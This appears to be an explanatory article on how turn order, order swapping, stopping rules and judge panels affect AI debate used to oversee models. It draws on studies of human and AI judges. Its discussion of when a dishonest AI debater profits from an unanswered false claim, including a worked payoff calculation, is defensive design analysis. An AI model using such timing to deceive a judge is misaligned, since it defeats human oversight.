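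Influence was measured on questions that the strong and weak models had answered differently when working alone. When the group's final answer was one of those two, it was the strong model's answer 80% of the time if that model spoke first and 59% if it spoke last. The group's accuracy was 68.8% with the strong model first and 66.4% with it last.

The difference in accuracy is much smaller than the difference in influence. Only about 45% of the questions counted towards the influence figures, so a 21-point change affects roughly nine questions in 100. On some of those, either the strong model or both models were wrong.

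When the strong model spoke last, it had just read two answers from the weaker side, which often agreed with each other. It was in a similar position to the mock jurors in Davis's experiment who favoured acquittal but had to vote right after three guilty votes. Xu and colleagues always had the two weaker models speak consecutively, so their results can't separate the disadvantage of speaking late from the pressure of facing a majority. The strong model's tendency to give way seems to be part of the explanation. When the researchers instructed a strong model that spoke last to be less agreeable, its influence rose by about 10 points and the group's accuracy by 1.6 points.

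Advocates in an AI debate can't change sides like this. Carro and colleagues, for example, forbade their debaters to concede and had a separate judge decide. In multi-agent debate, the speakers also vote, so the first speaker can win by changing the others' minds before they do. That process is closer to a jury's deliberation than to the lawyers' speeches. The first-speaker effect is therefore poor evidence about who wins when two committed opponents argue in front of a judge.

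In groups of agents, speaking order can have a different effect from the order in which answers appear on the page. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which agents first wrote their views independently, so none could adapt to an earlier speaker. The researchers then rearranged those views in the text that the agents read before updating their answers. The later views had more influence, so a recency effect replaced the first-speaker advantage.

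### How much do AI judges care about position?

The purest test of position asks a judge which of two finished answers is better. Neither answer replies to the other, so any advantage from coming second is due to position alone. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta this way. Their position bias scored 0.04 or less, while their bias towards particular styles scored from 0.10 to 0.76. They mostly preferred text with formatting such as headings and bullet points to plain prose.

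If this holds for debates, coming second in the transcript would explain little of the second debater's success in the study by Carro and colleagues, and the extra reply and the way the debaters got their answers would be more likely explanations. But a judge that treats two separate answers fairly may still favour one side of a debate, because a debate is longer and its parts depend on one another. Kenton and colleagues found more position bias in debate than in simpler formats, and both of the GPT models that judged real criminal cases, described earlier, showed a recency effect.

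### Why do the results point in different directions?

Part of the disagreement comes from what the second speaker could do. In Carro and colleagues' sequential debates, the second debater had an extra reply. In the detective-story debates, Liu and colleagues planned both sides' points in advance. Each side's rebuttal answered the other side's planned accusation, and side B's rebuttal did not respond to side A's. Side B therefore spoke last without the usual benefit of hearing all of side A's case before replying. In this respect, the debates were more like simultaneous ones that every judge read in the same order. A first-speaker advantage in these debates is compatible with a second-speaker advantage in debates where the second speaker can use an extra reply.

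The reading conditions may also have favoured the first speaker. Participants opened one turn at a time, with a short timer on each, and gave a single verdict at the end. Judging by the timers, a whole debate was only about 600 to 800 words long. Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model predicts primacy when people judge short, simple material at the end, but recency when the material is complex. Side A also introduced the crime to people who knew nothing about it, which could have shaped the story they used to understand side B. An AI judge, by contrast, receives the complete transcript at once. Nobody has shown that this difference explains why the six models did better when the culprit's accuser spoke second.

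The type of question could also matter. A capable judge can check the last argument about a logic problem step by step, but a moral dilemma offers less to check, so an unanswered closing point might influence the judge more. This could help explain why Carro and colleagues found an order effect and Kenton and colleagues did not. However, the judge of the moral dilemmas usually kept to one answer whoever was arguing, which suggests that closing points rarely changed its decision.

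The studies also measured different things. Carro and colleagues counted which debater won, while Kenton and colleagues measured how often the judge was right. The invented example above shows how an order effect can appear in the first measure but not in the second. The detective stories show how this could happen with real judges. In the debates without a manipulation, 71% of people chose the side that spoke first. Across all the debates, about 52% chose correctly. If people simply preferred the first speaker, reversing the order in every story would lower accuracy in two of them and raise it in the other two. Overall accuracy would stay close to 52%, although many individual verdicts would change.

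Turn order can change average accuracy when the side that is right speaks in one position more often than in others. For example, Xu and colleagues gave more influence to the agent with the better answers by moving the strong model to the front. Turn order could also change average accuracy if an extra reply helps an honest debater more than a dishonest one.

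## Which turn structure should an AI debate use?

When an AI model is the judge, simultaneous turns with order swapping are the best default. Both debaters work from the same information, and the designer can check whether the verdict depends on who appears first. But neither side can answer the other's last argument. If quick replies matter more than exact symmetry, sequential turns in a random order are a reasonable alternative. No experiment has compared all the options below, so this advice rests mainly on which problems each can fix.

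| Turn structure | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous turns with order swapping | The second debater's extra reply, and a judge's general preference for one position | Unanswered last claims by both sides |
| Sequential turns in random order | A systematic advantage for one side across many debates | An advantage for one speaker within each debate |
| One side always speaks last | Unanswered last claims by the other side | Unanswered last claims by the side that speaks last |
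| No new claims in the last turn | New claims that nobody can answer | Unanswered reinterpretations of old evidence, and any recency effect |
| A stopping point the debaters can't predict | The certainty that a particular claim will go unanswered | A last speaker, whoever it turns out to be |

### Direct reply or equal information?

In a sequential debate, Bob answers Alice's newest argument immediately, while in a simultaneous debate he answers it a round later, and the two may spend a round arguing about different points. Missing replies seem to matter. Michael and colleagues examined the debates between people that their judges got wrong, and found that the honest debater had failed to respond to the opponent in 21% of them. But those debates were sequential after the opening statements, so taking turns doesn't guarantee a reply.

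The argument for simultaneous turns is that they give both debaters the last word. Kovařík and Carey point out that a debater who knows the opponent can't respond can get away with much bolder claims. If the debaters alternate, only the one who speaks last has this opportunity.

Simultaneous turns also make order swapping possible. In a sequential transcript, a swap would put Bob's replies before the arguments they answer. It also wouldn't remove his extra reply, because he wrote it after reading Alice's argument.

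The usual substitute is to run a second debate with the other side opening, as Carro and colleagues did in 2025. But the second debate contains different arguments, so if the verdict changes, the researcher can't tell whether the order or the new arguments caused it.

### Why a fair order can still give wrong answers

In the detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues, people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Differences between the stories may explain some of this gap, but suppose order caused all of it.

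If a designer chooses the speaking order by coin toss, average accuracy is (63% + 41%) / 2 = 52%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing the winner. A random order is fair because both sides are equally likely to get the worse position. Always letting the truthful side speak first would raise accuracy to 63%, but the designer would already have to know which side was truthful.

Removing the judges' preference for the first speaker would not help much either. They chose the first speaker 63% of the time when it was right and 59% of the time when it was wrong, so being right raised its chance of being chosen by only four percentage points. Judges who understood the case equally poorly but had no preference for either position would still be right only about 52% of the time. To do better, they need better evidence or a better understanding of it, which changing the speaking order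 does not give them.

### What can two swapped judgments recover?

An AI judge can read the same debate in both orders without remembering the first reading. Suppose its accuracy is also 63% in one order and 41% in the other, and that it never favours a side for speaking second. Its pairs of verdicts must then divide as follows.

| Verdicts in the two orders | Share of debates |
|---|---|
| Correct side both times | 41% |
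| Wrong side both times | 37% |
| Whichever side appears first | 22% |

If the designer settles the split verdicts by tossing a coin, half of that 22% are right, and total accuracy is 41% + 11% = 52%. A single reading in a random order gives the same accuracy. The two methods are equally accurate for any judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, because an order-dependent verdict is right half the time under either method. This is consistent with Kenton and colleagues finding no clear gain from using both orders.

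Swapping the order identifies the 22% of debates in which order decided the verdict, and the designer can send those to another judge. The other verdicts deserve only a little more trust, because a judge can be wrong in both orders. In this example, 53% of them (41 of every 78) are right.

Averaging a judge's probabilities across both orders can recover the right answer even when its two verdicts conflict. If a judge gives the truthful side 85% when it appears first and 45% when it appears second, the average is 65%, which favours the truthful side. If the probabilities are 60% and 20%, the average is 40%, which favours the other side. Averaging therefore finds the right answer only when the judge leans towards it after the effects of position cancel out.

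It can't add an argument that neither debater made. In the bridge example, if the last round in either order ends with an unanswered claim about a crack in beam B, the judge never learns about the brace.

### Who gets the last word, and who knows when it comes?

Giving the defendant the last word, as German law does, makes sense if convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Some AI debates have similarly unequal risks. A company deciding whether to run some code might rather reject safe code than run harmful code, and so let the side arguing that the code is dangerous speak last. Nobody has tested this reasoning in AI debate, and it assumes that speaking last helps. The people judging the detective stories did better when the truthful side spoke first, so a designer should measure the effect of turn order before relying on it.

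A ban on new claims in the last turn is hard to enforce because a judge must decide whether a point is new. Kovařík and Carey note a similar difficulty with repetition, since a program can stop debaters from repeating a string of text, but a judge must decide whether they have merely rephrased an old point. The ban is easier to enforce when debaters quote from a document. The software used by Khan and colleagues already checks that quotations are genuine, and a similar program could reject any that had not appeared earlier in the debate.

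The ban can also block an honest reply. In the holiday debate, the expedited passport service is a new fact, and Bob needs it to answer Alice's objection. A better rule would allow a new fact in the last turn only if it answers an earlier claim. In a three-round simultaneous debate, the designer could apply this rule to both sides in round 3, so each could answer everything the other claimed in rounds 1 and 2. Neither side could then challenge the new facts in the other's answers.

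An unpredictable ending works on the debaters' incentives. Suppose a false claim raises the judge's belief in a debater's answer by 30 points if nobody replies, and lowers it by 20 if the opponent exposes the lie. A debater who knows that the debate is about to end gains 30 points by lying. If there is only a one-in-three chance that it will end, the average result is

(1/3 × 30) − (2/3 × 20) = −3.3 points

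and the lie no longer pays. With these numbers, lying pays only if the chance of ending is above 40%.

In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judges decided when to stop. The researchers think this pressure helps explain why their debates improved accuracy when Parrish and colleagues' earlier debates of one or two turns had not. But Michael and colleagues' judges could also question the debaters, and these judges had no access to the story, while the earlier judges had 90 seconds to skim it. The effect of an uncertain length on its own remains untested.

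A random ending could also reward stalling. Kovařík and Carey describe misleading objections that sound plausible and take a whole round or more to answer. If the debate ends right after one of these, the objection goes unanswered. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round after the first and after any change in the judge's preferred answer. A designer could require these rounds and then end the debate at random.

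A debate can sometimes stop early without changing the verdict. Suppose the arguments are independent pieces of evidence and both debaters use their strongest first. The judge favours "yes" at odds of 10 to 1, and the debater arguing for "no" has three arguments left. If that debater's most recent argument only doubled the odds of "no", the remaining three can multiply those odds by eight at most, so the judge would still favour "yes".

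### How is an AI judge different from a juror?

Jurors hear testimony once, over hours or days, and forget some of it. They may lean towards one side long before they hear from the other. An AI judge usually receives the whole transcript at once and can draw on any part of it when it answers. No time passes for the judge between the first argument and the last, so the research on forgetting and overnight breaks doesn't apply.

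Order can still matter to a model. Most language models process text from left to right, so they process Bob's argument with Alice's available, but process Alice's without Bob's. That could produce an order effect even without forgetting. A model that answers after every round is more like a juror, because its earlier answers become part of the text it processes next.

People who judge debates also differ from jurors in how much they have to take in. The sessions run by Michael and colleagues averaged about 1,000 words, far less than the testimony in most trials.

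The next table lists ideas from jury research that a designer might borrow, and whether anyone has tested them on debate judges.

| Finding or procedure from juries | Equivalent in AI debate | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Judging item by item encourages recency | Ask for one final probability instead of running ones | Untested |
| Alternating the evidence reduces swings in opinion | Debate one issue at a time | Untested |
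| Judges can explain the law before the evidence | Give the judge criteria before the debate | Untested, though worked examples did not help AI judges |
| Judges warn jurors against deciding too soon | Warn the judge about order and persuasive tricks | Untested |
| Jurors can ask questions | Let the judge question the debaters | Tested, with no improvement in accuracy |
| Juries must usually be unanimous | Make a panel of judges agree | Tested on AI judges, with lower accuracy |

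Running probabilities show the debaters what the judge still doubts, and they help the judge decide when to stop. Michael and colleagues collected them in every debate, so they had no comparison group for testing whether this caused a recency effect. A cautious designer could let the judge comment and ask questions in each round but leave the probability until the end. This would also stop debaters from guessing when the judge is ready to finish.

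Debating one issue at a time would keep each claim close to its answer. Alice and Bob could spend one round on passports and the next on hotels, with Alice opening the first and Bob the second. The order would still give one debater an advantage if one issue mattered more than the other. Alternating the evidence didn't remove the recency effect among the law students, so the judge might also give the last issue extra weight.

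Liu and colleagues suggest instructing judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before deciding. In the closest test of this, Kenton and colleagues gave AI judges up to six worked examples and found no significant improvement. Telling the judges to reason step by step either made no clear difference or lowered their accuracy. These were 2024 models, and stronger ones may make better use of such help.

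Warnings might make people fairer judges without making them more accurate. Of the 297 people who read a manipulated detective-story debate, 88 correctly identified the manipulated side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but named the real culprit about as often (52% against 51%). They answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

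### Would a panel of judges do better?

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported the most direct test of jury-like panels in AI debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 little-known points of science and technology, such as American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s. People chose between two statements, read one debate and chose again. Among the 92 who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%.

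The researchers then combined people's answers into 72 groups of three that never met. With votes weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = .028). With a simple majority vote, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%.

Most of that 20-point rise came from reading the debate, since the researchers used the same voting method before and after. Weighting the votes raised the number of groups with the right answer only from 45 to 47. A simple vote also helped about as much as one would expect by chance. In the three experiments that supplied the groups, about 59% of people were right after the debate. If three people each have a 59% chance of being right and judge independently, their majority is right about 63% of the time.

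Discussion didn't improve accuracy. Another 127 people discussed the debate in small online groups for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy was 63% before and 62% after.

Discussion affected AI panels differently depending on their members. The researchers gave some AI judges a true general belief about the topic and others a false one, then recorded how often judges in the minority changed their answer.

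| Panel | Minority with the correct answer gives it up | Minority with the wrong answer corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, a correct minority was more likely to give way than an incorrect one. In mixed panels, an incorrect minority was more likely to give way, although the difference between the two kinds of panel was statistically significant only with seven judges. Discussion raised accuracy in the mixed seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not explain these results.

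Requiring three identical models to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. In human juries, a unanimity rule gave the majority a reason to keep listening, but here it mostly made the minority switch. More than half of the minority judges did so, compared with a quarter when agreement wasn't required.

Carro and colleagues used simultaneous turns with order swapping throughout, so their results can't show whether a panel reduces the effect of turn order. A designer could try to reduce it by having some judges read Alice first and others Bob first. Suppose three independent judges have the accuracy figures from the detective stories. If all three read the debate in the same order, their majority is right 69% of the time when the truthful side comes first and 37% when it comes second. If the panel is split, the majority is right 59% of the time when two judges read the truthful side first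 and 47% when only one does. Splitting the panel makes the verdict depend much less on order but leaves average accuracy at about 53%.
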